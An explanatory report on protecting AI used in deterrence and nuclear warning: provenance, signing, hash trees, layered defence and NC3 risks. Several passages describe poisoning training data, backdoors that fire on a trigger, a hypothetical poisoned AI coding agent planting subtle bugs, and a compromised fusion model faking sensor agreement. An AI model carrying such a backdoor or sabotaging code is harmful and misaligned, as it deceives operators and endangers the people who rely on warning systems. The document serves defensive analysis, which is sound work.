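# Layered security for AI systems used in deterrence: data provenance, encryption and endpoint protection against AI-enabled attacks

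## What has to be protected, and how layers of defence add up

Deterrence means discouraging attackers by convincing them that an attack would fail or do them more harm than good. States have long relied on radars and satellites that detect missile launches, links that carry orders to the forces and, more recently, software and staff that keep intruders out of government networks. Some of these systems now contain artificial intelligence (AI), or soon will. An AI deterrent system is any system with AI components that helps a state discourage attack. Attackers have AI as well, and the practical problem is how to stop them from stealing or manipulating the models, the data and the computers these systems run on.

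Missile warning is the most obvious example. Operators have little time to interpret patchy sensor data on very fast objects. Space Systems Command's *The Guardian's Edge*, an account of how the US Space Force sorts its AI tools, mentions an application that helps a missile warning unit immediately identify the type of missile it is tracking. The wording is "could include", which expresses an ambition and doesn't show that the tool has been fielded. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) reports that the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, has asked companies for software that fuses live video, satellite imagery, radar and classified reports into one picture of the threat. Results should appear within five seconds of the data arriving, preferably two. Each alert would carry a confidence score and could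 go to an analyst or straight into an automated workflow.

Command support covers the planning and decision aids around a commander. The Department of War's *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance* lists a project named Agent Network, which is to develop AI for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it). In trials that the US Air Force ran in 2025, two AI systems from outside vendors produced more than 6,000 proposed solutions to 20 battlefield problems within an hour, according to ExecutiveGov's *How the Air Force Is Deploying AI*. That is about a hundred a minute, too many for staff to check by hand at that pace. US Space Command went more slowly at a planning meeting in November 2025, where staff chose the reference documents that went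 into the AI tools and then verified the output, as Oxford (2026) reports in *US Space Command APEX summit explores AI for campaign planning*. Defense Daily's *STRATCOM* reports that Admiral Richard Correll, head of the command in charge of US nuclear forces, named AI integration alongside the modernisation of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that warn of attack and carry orders to nuclear forces, though this does not mean that the AI will go into NC3.

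Automated cyber defence is the most ordinary kind of AI deterrent system, since banks and hospitals use much the same software. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) says AI can sort alerts, piece together what an intruder did, and carry out several response plans in parallel at machine speed while people keep the high-impact decisions. ExecutiveGov reports that the US Air Force has awarded a $40 million contract for an AI-enabled security operations centre, the unit that watches networks for intruders. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's summary, *Trump Administration Releases Cyber Strategy for America and Related Executive Order* (2026), the US cyber strategy of March 2026 combines a more aggressive deterrence posture with faster adoption of AI for network defence.

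Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, need the same protection, even though they are commercial products and most of their users have nothing to do with defence. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, note that US defence and security agencies have reportedly used models from the company Anthropic for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. They add that the Commerce Department reportedly put export controls on two of those models on 12 June 2026 and lifted them on 30 June. An executive order of 2 June had already made it US policy to protect American intellectual property from theft, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026). Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that Washington should treat the security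 of these companies as a national security responsibility, where today it is largely a business decision. Security assessments put both OpenAI and Anthropic no higher than level 3 on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026).

### What there is to attack

An AI model is a very long calculation with adjustable numbers, called weights, that are set during training. A training program runs an example through the calculation, compares the result with the intended one, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this for an enormous number of examples. People don't write the resulting rules and can't simply read them off the weights. After training, the weights usually stay fixed while the model processes new data. An AI agent is a model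 that carries out a task over many steps by using software tools. It can search files or run a command, then use the result to choose the next step, often without a person approving each one.

Suppose a warning centre runs a model that classifies missiles from infrared and radar data. Its training data consists of recorded and simulated launches, and anyone who slips mislabelled launches into it can train the model to miss a certain flight path. An attacker who can fake the live sensor feeds does not need to touch the model. An adversary with a copy of the weights can run the classifier privately and test decoys against it until one works. A single altered line in the ordinary code that loads the data and displays the alert could suppress a warning. The keys that encrypt and sign all of this are also targets, as are the endpoints, meaning the servers, laptops and control terminals on which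 people and programs work.

Much of the protection comes from a few cryptographic tools. A hash is a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 256-bit fingerprint from a file of any size, and changing one pixel of a radar image gives a completely different result. A hash proves little on its own, because an intruder who swaps the file can also swap the fingerprint stored beside it. A digital signature addresses this by combining the hash with the supplier's secret key, so that anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that file. The signature doesn't show that the file's contents are true, since a supplier can sign bad data in good faith.

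Encryption scrambles data so that only somebody with the right key can read it. The defender still has to guard the key, but that is easier than guarding a huge file. A processor ordinarily has to decrypt data before it can compute on it. This matters for AI in particular, because model weights that are protected on disk and on the network are exposed in memory while the model runs.

Security specialists sort the harm an attacker can do into three categories, which *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) applies to AI. Confidentiality means secrets stay secret, and the standard breach is theft of model weights. Integrity means nobody has tampered with the model, its training data or the machinery around it. The paper's example of a breach is a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Availability means the system works when its owner needs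 it, which an attacker can prevent by flooding an AI data centre with traffic until it stops responding.

Banerjee and Aarne think integrity gets the least attention of these, partly because attacks on it can be so hard to detect. They separate *sabotage*, which makes a model worse at its job, from *subversion*, which makes the model work for the attacker. Sabotage tends to show up in performance tests, but a subverted model can pass those tests and misbehave only when a trigger appears. They give the possible example of an autonomous weapon with a backdoor that makes it avoid targets carrying a certain visual marker. They argue that companies will largely protect availability on their own, because outages cost them money. That reasoning fits commercial AI better than a missile warning system, which has no customers, so a government has to specify and pay for its availability.

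### Denial and punishment

Deterrence has historically come in two forms, which the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, labels denial and punishment. Denial convinces an opponent that he will not reach his goals. Punishment threatens him with costs if he tries. A crude way to picture the difference is to say that an attack pays when

chance of success × value of success > expected cost.

Denial affects the left side of that inequality and punishment affects the right. Nakao's *Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment* (2019) builds a formal model on much the same contrast, in which denial raises the probability of stopping an aggressor by disrupting his forces, while punishment raises his costs by damaging what his society values. For a physical example, RAND's *Deterring Russia and Iran* associates the ability to reinforce quickly with denial and stationing extra strike weapons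 with punishment.

Computer security is mostly denial, and whether that is enough is disputed. The Stimson Center's *Beyond Denial* argues that defence and resilience alone appear insufficient against the present volume of cyber attacks, and that holding states accountable would add to deterrence. Similarly, experts surveyed for *AI Security Priorities* (2026), by Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, rated as most important a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets, with prepared responses such as sanctions. Only 14 people took part in the workshop behind the ranking, and some of the paper's authors work for firms that sell AI security services. However, the firms' disclosed interests lie mainly in other recommendations, such as auditing and testing defences.

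Deterrence by denial and deterrence by punishment both depend on systems that their owner can trust. Denial requires the defender to notice an attack and react in time. Much of its value comes earlier, because the power to deny also shapes an opponent's calculations before he attacks, as *Beyond deterrence* (2023) points out. An opponent who has secretly altered the warning model will calculate differently. Punishment also requires knowing who attacked and having the means to strike back afterwards. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), written at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, lists the loss of each among the ways AI could make deterrence fail. Even without tampering, leaders who distrust their own warning data in a crisis may hesitate over a real attack or react to a false one.

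### How layers add up

No single protection is good enough for systems like these, so engineers use several layers. The US standards agency NIST's glossary entry *defense-in-depth* defines this strategy as integrating people, technology and operations to set up barriers across multiple layers of an organisation. In the national definitions collected in Fraunhofer's *Defence in Depth*, the purpose of having several layers is to guard against the failure of any one component. Against tampering with an AI model, Banerjee and Aarne propose four layers: secure infrastructure, audits of the training data, audits of the finished model, and monitoring of the model in use.

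How much do layers buy? Take three of them, say a filter on the training data, a test of the finished model and a monitor that watches it in use. Suppose each one misses a tenth of the attacks that reach it. (The figures are invented; nobody has measured such rates for a real AI deterrent system in public.) If the layers fail independently of one another, an attack gets past all three with probability

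0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

Defence in depth is attractive because three mediocre barriers can together work as well as one very good one, but only if they fail independently of each other.

Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures have a cause that all three share. Perhaps all three run on the same server, or one stolen administrator password switches them all off. Engineers speak of a common-cause failure when one event or flaw defeats several layers at once. The shared cause strikes in a tenth of 10% of attempts, which is 1%, and when it strikes everything falls together. Each layer's remaining failures, 9%, are still independent. The chance of getting through is then about

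0.01 + 0.09³ ≈ 0.0107, or 1.1%.

That is more than ten times worse than before, although each layer on its own is as good as it was. Testing the filter, the test suite and the monitor separately would not reveal the difference.

In general, with *n* layers that each fail at rate *q*, and a share *b* of those failures having a common cause, the probability that every layer fails is roughly *bq* + ((1 − *b*)*q*)ⁿ. Adding layers shrinks only the second term. A fourth layer in the example lowers the total from 1.07% to 1.01%, whereas it would cut the risk tenfold if the layers were independent. Money is better spent on reducing the first term, either by making the layers less alike or by finding what they share.

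All of this concerns a single attempt. An attacker who can try *N* times, with chance *p* of success each time, succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. If *p* is 0.1%, the chance of at least one success in a thousand attempts is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Number of attempts | Layers fully independent (0.1% per attempt) | A tenth of failures shared (1.1% per attempt) |
|---|---|---|
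| 1 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 66% |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% |

The odds in the table also depend on the attempts being independent of one another, which they often are not. Sending the same booby-trapped file a thousand times amounts to one attempt. If the shared flaw is fixed, such as a bug in software that all the layers use, an attacker who knows the bug gets in every time, while one who does not know it gains nothing from it. The real odds will therefore be higher or lower than those in the table.

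Failed attempts can also reveal the attacker. Suppose each failure carries a 1% chance that the defender notices and permanently shuts the attacker out. The attacker's overall chance of success then levels off at about 9% with independent layers and about 52% with the shared weakness, however many attempts he makes. Detection therefore helps even when it catches only one failure in a hundred, because it limits *N*. It helps much less against an attacker who can return under a new identity.

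### What changes when the attacker has AI

An attacker with AI can change two of the numbers above. One is the number of attempts. Generous and colleagues give an example from codebreaking. A team of half a dozen mathematicians might spend a million dollars developing one long-shot idea for factoring large numbers, a problem on which some widely used encryption depends. They estimate that AI agents could generate and test a thousand ideas in minutes for a few hundred dollars. These figures are rough estimates, and the thousand ideas may well include none as good as the mathematicians' one. But if checking an idea takes little time and money, a tiny chance of success per try is enough, because the attacker can discard the failures and keep the one success. Generous and colleagues have scientific problems in mind, but many steps of a break-in are also easy to check, such as testing whether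 a password works.

Attackers' staff time used to limit how many attacks they could attempt. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that attackers now use AI to automate reconnaissance, write attack tools and sort through stolen data, and that less skilled people can do work that once required a specialist. It also warns that the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation is shrinking, which leaves defenders less time to repair it. These warnings are general, and measurements are needed to determine how much of an attack current AI agents can carry out alone.

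The other number is the share of failures with a common cause, or more exactly the attacker's ability to find one. The 0.1% figure applies to an attacker who tries the layers blindly. An attacker who knows the whole system can look for a route on which the weak spots line up, so the layers are not independent against him. The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives a hypothetical example from the defender's side, in which in-house testers give an AI model the organisation's system plans, access rights and known flaws. The model links a harmless-looking misconfiguration, an account with too many permissions and a minor software bug into a path through the network. Each would rank low on a repair list. People could already find such chains, but slowly, whereas an AI model can keep looking after every change to the system. Defenders can run the same search and start with better knowledge of the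 system, but they have to close every path while an attacker needs only one, so it is not obvious who gains more.

AI can also be the common cause. Banerjee and Aarne describe a hypothetical 2028 in which a handful of AI coding agents write about 95% of new code at the top US technology companies. Foreign intelligence officers poison the training data of one agent, which begins to plant subtle bugs in the software it writes for American users. Banks, defence contractors and government agencies install that software for nine months before anyone notices. If the same agent wrote the data filter, the login system and the monitor, all three would share a flaw that adding more layers written by that agent would not remove. Gekker and colleagues write more generally that AI-written code, together with faster attacks, creates systemic risk rather than isolated failures.

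This also applies to military systems, although the most specialised of them may be less exposed. In the Space Force's scheme, tools for a particular profession often start from a general-purpose model that a large technology company has trained, and then receive further training on specialised data. Any backdoor in the general-purpose model could carry over into these tools. A missile classifier that engineers train from scratch on the military's own recordings would not inherit such a backdoor, but it might still run on code that an AI model wrote. Bartley Stewart, the data and AI officer at Space Systems Command, sees much of the technology's power in such uses, "using AI to make other tools".

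## AI in nuclear warning and command

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) must meet two competing demands, that nuclear forces can always carry out a president's order and that they never fire without one. The US system grew piece by piece from the 1950s and now has more than 250 components (Cortino and Murphy, 2026, *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*). The Pentagon is replacing much of the old analogue equipment with digital networks, which makes it easier to add AI but also gives attackers more targets. NC3 is a good first case because its operators were dealing with false data decades before anyone considered using a trained model to sort it.

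### From sensor to order

Infrared satellites can detect the heat of a missile's engine within minutes of lift-off. Radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and the United Kingdom then track the missile. Computers merge these reports, calculate where and when the missile will land, and compare the result with intelligence databases to assess whether the alarm is genuine. Once the data crosses a preset threshold, such as a strong heat signature, the system raises an alert automatically, as Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) explain in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*. The alert goes to command centres, including the main one in the Pentagon, where officers check it against other sources.

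*On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) describes the series of conference calls that follows a warning. One call is for assessing the warning. If the evidence gets stronger, the president and senior commanders coordinate the response on another call over secure lines, and a final call is for overseeing the sending of orders. The whole process has to fit into 15 to 30 minutes for a missile from another continent, and perhaps only a few minutes for one from a nearby submarine.

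A US president who decides to strike picks from a set of prepared options and proves his identity with codes from a card he carries. The command centre turns his choice into a short encrypted message and sends it by several routes at once, including by satellite and by aircraft that trail long antennas to reach submerged submarines. Crews check the message against sealed codes they already hold, and two people have to act together. Most US weapons also have an electronic lock that opens only with an authorised code.

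Encryption, sealed codes, two-person crews and locks protect launch orders against forgery. The information sent from sensors up to the president depends much more on cross-checking. An attacker would therefore probably find it easier to change what leaders see than to forge an order. Most proposed uses of AI also involve the information sent to leaders.

### What AI does there now

Hays traces automation in missile warning back to the computers that processed radar data for US air defence in the 1950s. According to Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, missile warning still relies on rule-based AI, in which the software follows explicit rules to identify a launch and passes the result to people for validation. The most specific report of anything newer concerns Pathfinder, a tool at the North American Aerospace Defense Command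 (NORAD) that combines previously separate data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture. Mishra and Reiner take this from a 2021 news report and don't say how much weight Pathfinder has in judging a nuclear attack.

The Pentagon's 2018 review of nuclear policy did not mention AI directly. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". Even so, Hays writes that the United States has made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

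Saltini and colleagues go further and call it highly likely that the integration of cutting-edge AI is already under way. Their evidence is indirect. They cite agreements under which OpenAI and Anthropic work with US nuclear weapons laboratories, but testing a model on research problems, or checking whether it leaks nuclear knowledge, is very different from using it in a warning centre. They also expect AI in a new Navy data link, though they note that its manufacturer doesn't mention any. They acknowledge that much of NC3 is classified and that their conclusion is an inference. The public record thus supports the claim that missile warning uses rule-based software and that NORAD uses a data-fusion tool. It is only a plausible guess that a trained model already helps to decide whether a nuclear attack is real.

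### The exercise that looked like an attack

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD and other US command posts showed a large Soviet missile attack. Data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system. As Hays recounts, the error pushed nuclear forces to a higher state of alert. Officers held a conference to assess the threat but did not go on to the next stage, the missile attack conference. They checked the satellites and radars directly, and none had detected a launch.

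In today's terms, this was a failure of data provenance, the record of where data came from, who changed it and when. The exercise data was intact and nobody had forged it, but nothing attached to it identified it as exercise data. Checking a hash would not have helped, since a hash only shows whether a file has changed. A label identifying the source would have helped if it had stayed with the data all the way to the screen and if the live display had rejected everything without a live sensor's label. Signing each sensor's output with its own key is one way to produce a label that is hard to fake.

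Another false alarm followed in June 1980, when a failing computer chip put false missile counts into the messages NORAD sent to other command posts. Labels on the sensor data would not have caught this fault, because the sensor data was correct. NORAD would have needed a signature on the outgoing message, computed before the message reached the chip. Provenance has to cover every step at which a machine can change the data, including the very large step of merging hundreds of feeds with an AI model.

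### Two kinds of sensor

Pentagon guidance issued after these alarms, which Hays quotes, calls for "two independent information sources using different physical principles". Specialists call this dual phenomenology, and it usually means using an infrared satellite and a radar. Reflected sunlight can fool an infrared sensor but returns no radar echo. Space debris returns an echo but has no burning engine for the satellite to detect. Two satellites of the same type would be a much weaker check because the same glint could fool both.

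Accounts differ on how strictly the rule applies. Saltini and colleagues write that a US alert requires detection by at least two independent sensor systems, but Hays thinks indications from the warning satellites alone might be enough to wake the president. Both could be right if one sensor is enough to start preparations and two are needed to confirm an attack.

To see what the rule buys, suppose that each channel gives a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000. (The real rates are not public.) A single channel would then raise a false alarm about once every three years. If the channels are independent, the chance that both do so on the same day is

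0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001,

which is 1 day in 1,000,000, or about once in 2,700 years.

An AI model that merges both channels into a single assessment becomes a common cause of failure for them. If a flaw makes the model falsely report agreement between satellite and radar on 1 day in 1,000, the rate of false confirmations returns to 1 in 1,000, although both sensors work exactly as before. This calculation assumes that the flaw is accidental. An attacker who has compromised the model can choose when to trigger a false confirmation, including in the middle of a crisis.

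Requiring two channels to agree also increases the chance of missing a real attack. If each channel misses 1% of real attacks, the combined system misses about 2%. Confirmation also requires a second sensor that can detect the missile. Hays notes that the United States has shut down its south-facing warning radars in Texas and Georgia, which leaves a gap that an attacker could exploit with missiles or manoeuvring glide vehicles from that direction.

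### Four ways a compromise could matter

A false warning here means a false alarm like the one in 1979, but caused deliberately by an enemy. In peacetime, the people on duty would have good reason to doubt a sudden massive attack. They would have less reason in the scenario Hays sketches, where diplomacy between NATO and Russia has collapsed, Russia is dispersing its mobile missiles and satellites are picking up ambiguous heat signatures. A false alarm would be harder to dismiss then because it would match what people already feared.

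In a **missed warning**, the attacker makes the model treat real launches as clutter, perhaps through a backdoor. How much the attacker gains depends on how many of the victim's weapons would survive a surprise attack. The United States keeps submarines at sea that could still retaliate, so blinding its warning system would not disarm it, as long as orders still reach the submarines. A country with a few missiles at known sites could lose nearly all of them before it noticed the attack.

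**False confidence** means that leaders trust a confirmation more than they should. Suppose a real attack has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of happening on a given day and the sensors would certainly detect it. With independent channels, false confirmations are just as rare, so a confirmed alert has a 50% chance of being real. With the flawed fusion model, there are about 1,000 false confirmations for every real attack, and the chance falls to 0.1%. The alert looks the same on screen in both cases, and a president who still relied on the 50% figure would overestimate the chance of a real attack by a factor of 500.

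The last effect is the **fear that one's own forces are already disabled**. A government that finds intruders in its command network may wonder whether its missiles will still work later, which gives it a reason to fire them now. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, an article about how network layout affects the risk of nuclear war, suggests that a small nuclear power such as North Korea would need little prompting to think this way. North Korea's 2022 nuclear law allows pre-emptive use if a fatal attack on important strategic targets appears imminent.

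A convincing rumour or a misread intrusion would be enough to cause this fear, even without a real compromise. Many NC3 systems also carry ordinary military traffic, which makes misreading more likely. Hays points out, for example, that the satellites that would relay a nuclear order mostly serve conventional forces. An enemy who attacked them to slow down an army could appear to be preparing a nuclear first strike.

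*Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* rates attacks that exploit trust in data as the most dangerous cyberattacks for escalation. It also explains why a central fusion model is an attractive design despite the risk. Networks with a few large hubs are efficient and easy to control, but a single attack on a hub can bring down much of the network. Networks with many small nodes and many paths survive attacks better but are slower and more expensive.

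However, the same article also reviews studies of past cyber operations, war games and survey experiments, which find no link between cyber operations and more violent crises. In some cases the operations seem to have eased tensions, possibly because people react less emotionally to a hacked computer than to a bomb. These findings are a good reason not to assume that every intrusion leads to war. It is much less certain that they apply to nuclear forces, because a government may react more strongly to a hacked missile warning system than to a hacked ministry.

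### An advantage that cannot be shown

*Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (2017), by the political scientists Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay, explains why a state that has disabled its opponent's missiles through a cyberattack would find it difficult to win a crisis by saying so. Secret access to a command network depends on a flaw that the victim doesn't know about, and a threat specific enough to be convincing also reveals what to repair. The attacker therefore keeps the access secret, which means it can't deter the opponent. Missiles, by contrast, remain a threat after the enemy has seen them, which is why states show them off.

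Both sides then enter the crisis with incompatible beliefs. Suppose country A privately thinks it has an 80% chance of blocking B's retaliation, while B puts that chance at 5%. B expects A to fear retaliation, so it stands firm. A isn't very afraid and stands firm too. B might back down if A could prove the 80% figure, but the proof would let B fix the flaw, and A's chance would then fall back towards 5%. Each side acts sensibly on what it believes, yet war is more likely than if both knew the truth.

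This reasoning works well for a software bug that engineers can fix in a day, but less well for NC3, where some equipment is decades old and, as Saltini and colleagues stress, modernisation has to proceed with zero downtime. If a repair takes months and the crisis lasts a week, A can reveal the flaw and keep most of its advantage. A could also hint at access without giving details. B might then dismiss the hint as a bluff, or believe it and feel pressure to launch while it still can.

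A may also be wrong about the 80%. It cannot fully rehearse an attack inside B's network without risking discovery, and duplicate nodes and spare routes make the effects of any attack hard to predict, as *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* points out. A cautious attacker would make a much lower estimate, bringing the two sides' beliefs closer together. Gartzke has elsewhere argued that cyber operations play only a minor role in nuclear stability because most have limited physical effects.

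An attacker whose AI finds many flaws could reveal one as proof and keep the rest, making secrecy less of an obstacle to threats. But defenders can run the same search, which makes any secret advantage shorter-lived.

### Is the AI worth the risk?

The case for AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is largely about saving time. People cannot read hundreds of sensor feeds in a few minutes, and a good model could distinguish missiles from debris and sunlight sooner than they can. Hays argues that clearer warning data would leave time for longer conferences among more decision-makers. AI could also detect a jammed communication link and reroute messages faster than an operator could. If leaders use the extra minutes to think, AI would make a mistaken launch less likely.

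An early answer from a machine can create pressure for an early decision, and Hays warns that faster processing could bypass the sensors that are meant to corroborate the first report. According to Mishra and Reiner, planners of nuclear systems have traditionally preferred software whose reasoning is transparent and predictable. Engineers can make a trained model give the same output for the same input every time, but they cannot find a mistake by reading its millions of weights, as they can by reading a written rule. A trained model also gives attackers more targets, notably its training data and any feeds from allies whose networks may be less secure.

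The balance between these considerations depends on what the AI does. Hays sorts possible uses by risk. He puts training simulators and predictive maintenance of antennas at the low end. Automatic rerouting of messages is in the middle, because it could accidentally cut a key decision-maker out of the conversation. Threat assessment by opaque models is at the top when it drives a launch decision. The ranking is illustrative, not measured, but it separates uses in which an error costs money from those in which it could start a war. A modest label can also understate a tool's risk, since "data fusion" sounds like a support function but determines what everyone else in the chain sees.

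### How secure are the systems underneath?

Public audits raise concerns about the cybersecurity of US weapons, although the most striking findings are several years old. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that Pentagon tests between 2012 and 2017 had routinely found serious weaknesses in nearly all weapon systems under development. One two-person team got into a system in an hour and took full control of it in a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. When testers made one system reboot, its operators did not suspect an attack because it often crashed anyway. A follow-up report in 2021 found that the Pentagon had awarded some weapon contracts without cybersecurity requirements.

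The GAO did not name the weapons in its 2018 report, so outsiders cannot tell whether they included any NC3 system. The Pentagon may have fixed many of the flaws since, but the testers mostly used simple tools and had none of today's AI. NC3's age has given it some protection, because old analogue equipment offers fewer openings to a remote attacker. Hays sees growing risk where old systems connect to new digital ones.

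NC3 systems such as the main warning satellites also go through a strict certification process that ordinary weapons do not. The rules are classified, and Hays notes that the Pentagon is deploying networks of smaller and partly commercial satellites faster than it can work out how to certify them. An AI model that merges certified and uncertified data would produce a picture of unknown reliability.

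### What a human in charge can and cannot prevent

No binding international rule requires human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, as Cortino and Murphy point out, though assurances of it are common. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on the need to keep such control, but their agreement has no public means of verification. US Strategic Command promises a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a decision to use nuclear weapons. Congress has declared that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out such a decision.

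These commitments matter because a compromised model cannot launch a missile if the launch requires a president's codes and two crew members to turn their keys. But the model can still mislead the president. Someone who sees only its output can reject it on instinct but has nothing to check it against. The promise to keep humans involved in "informing" the decision nominally covers this, but it is unclear how an officer could, in five minutes, verify an assessment based on 300 sensors.

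People also make mistakes when the data is right. In 1988 the crew of the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. Hays cites the case as a warning about automated speed, but the ship's computers had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, and crew members under pressure reported that it was descending. Better displays might have helped them, which supports the case for well-designed AI. Human oversight also depends on people having enough time and good information.

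The most useful safeguard is therefore to let officers read the satellite and radar reports separately, on equipment that the fusion model cannot alter. An attacker would then have to compromise the sensors as well as the model. This costs money and takes up some of the minutes that the AI was supposed to save, but officers in 1979 found out there were no missiles by going back to the sensors.

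## The 2025 allied guidance on tracking and signing AI data

Training data for AI models often carries nothing that identifies its source, like the exercise data that reached NORAD's live screens in 1979. In May 2025 the US National Security Agency (NSA) published advice on fixing this, together with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and the national cyber security centres of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. *AI Data Security* (2025) is for organisations that use AI in their daily work, including owners of national security systems, the defence industry, civilian federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. Most AI deterrent systems belong to organisations in these groups.

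The guidance is voluntary. In its announcement, the NSA (2025) called it critically relevant to the Defense Department and the defence industry, but only "encouraged" them to adopt it.

### What the agencies recommend

The agencies recommend ten practices. Organisations should choose reliable sources and record where data came from, check hashes when they store or move data, and have people sign the changes they make. They should process data on trusted infrastructure, sort it by sensitivity and restrict access accordingly, encrypt it, and keep it on certified storage devices. They should also mask private details, wipe old drives and reassess the risks regularly.

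The guidance also highlights three areas of risk. The first is the data supply chain, since an organisation that collects data from outsiders also takes in their mistakes and any data that intruders have tampered with. The second is poisoning, in which someone plants data in a training set to make the trained model misbehave. The third is data drift, which can happen without an attacker. The data a model receives in use gradually stops resembling its training data, for instance because a foreign military has introduced a new type of rocket engine or a supplier has switched from miles to kilometres.

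Drift and poisoning can look alike because both make the model worse. The agencies suggest that slow changes are more likely to indicate drift and abrupt ones an attack. That is a reasonable first guess, but an attacker who knows the rule can poison the data slowly. Good records are better evidence, because investigators can use them to check whether the trouble began when a new sensor or supplier was introduced.

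The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published broader guidance, covering the whole AI supply chain, in October 2025, and agencies from seven other countries joined a revised edition in March 2026. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on supply chain risks and mitigations for artificial intelligence* lists Japan, South Korea and Singapore among them. According to MLex's *Seven national cybersecurity agencies revise Australian AI supply-chain risk guidelines* (2026), the revision added advice to quarantine and test AI data before fully adopting it. This guidance is also voluntary, and each organisation decides which measures come first. The agencies do not appear to have published figures on how many organisations follow either document.

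### One image's path into a training set

Suppose a satellite takes an infrared image of a rocket launch, and engineers want to use the image to train a missile classifier. The ground station computes a hash as soon as the image arrives, then signs the hash together with facts such as which satellite took the image, when, and whether the launch was real or part of an exercise. If the station signed only the hash, somebody could later attach a false description to a genuine image.

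An analyst then crops the image and labels the missile type. The original stays unchanged, and the edited version becomes a new entry with its own hash, a reference to the original, a note of what changed and the analyst's signature. The NSA and its partners want a new entry even when someone permanently resizes or flips an image. If a batch of labels turns out to be wrong, investigators can see who signed them and what else that person worked on. The agencies also recommend signature methods that resist quantum computers.

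All entries go into an append-only log, which people can add to but cannot alter or shorten without anyone noticing. The agencies concede that owners sometimes have to delete old material. An owner can delete an image and still keep the log intact by leaving the image's hash in it.

Before each training run, software checks the database's certificate. If the check fails, the agencies advise stopping the run and auditing the whole database. An attacker can therefore delay training by altering a single file, but a delay is usually better than training the model on poisoned data.

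The display for a live warning feed should not reject every report that lacks a valid signature, because an attacker could then block real warnings by corrupting their signatures. A failed signature should at least alert the crew, who can then check the sensor directly.

### Eight files in a hash tree

If every file is signed separately, someone can delete a file and its signature without leaving any sign that it is missing. A hash tree (or Merkle tree) makes such deletions detectable by reducing the entire set to one value, the root, which the owner signs. In *RFC 9162*, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling specify such a tree for public logs of website certificates and note that the logging mechanism could be used for any kind of data.

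The computer first hashes each file. It then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, joins the results in pairs again, and continues until one value is left. Real hashes are too long to follow by eye, so take a toy version with two digits. To combine two neighbours, multiply the left one by 3 and the right one by 7, add the results and keep the last two digits. If the first two of eight image files have the fingerprints 12 and 47, the pair gives 3 × 12 + 7 × 47 = 365, which becomes 65. The whole tree looks like this, with the files' fingerprints at the bottom and the root at the top:

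```
                  62
            /            \
          88              14
        /    \          /    \
      65      99      86      08
     /  \    /  \    /  \    /  \
    12  47  31  58  61  29  90  34
```

Now somebody alters the third image, and its fingerprint changes from 31 to 72. Every value on the way up from that file changes as well.

| Value | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Third image | 31 | 72 |
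| Images 3 and 4 | 99 | 22 |
| Images 1 to 4 | 88 | 49 |
| Root | 62 | 45 |

The owner signed 62, so the change is obvious. To hide it, the attacker would need the owner's signing key or an altered image that still has the fingerprint 31. Finding such an image would be easy in the toy version, which has only a hundred possible fingerprints, but nobody knows a practical way to do it with SHA-256.

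The tree also makes it possible to check one file without the others. Suppose a laboratory has the third image and the signed root. The owner sends it three more values, 58, 65 and 14. The laboratory computes the fingerprint 31 from the image itself and then works its way up:

3 × 31 + 7 × 58 = 499, which becomes 99

3 × 65 + 7 × 99 = 888, which becomes 88

3 × 88 + 7 × 14 = 362, which becomes 62

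The result matches the signed root, so the image belongs to the set. Three values are enough because the set has 2³ = 8 files, which puts three levels above them in the tree. Each further level doubles the number of files, so a tree with 20 levels holds 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 files, and about 20 hashes are enough for a million. With SHA-256, these hashes take up 640 bytes. The laboratory does not need to see the other files, which may be secret.

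A similar check shows that nobody has rewritten the log. Suppose the log held only the first four images last month, and an inspector wrote down its root, 88. The inspector now needs only the value 14 to confirm that the new root of 62 includes the same four images. With real hashes, an operator who had swapped one of those images since then could not produce a value that fits.

A dishonest operator can still keep two logs and show different ones to different people. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the remedy to other mechanisms. In a military programme, the sensor operators, the training team and an outside inspector could each keep copies of the signed roots and compare them. This would offer little protection if one administrator's password gave access to all the copies.

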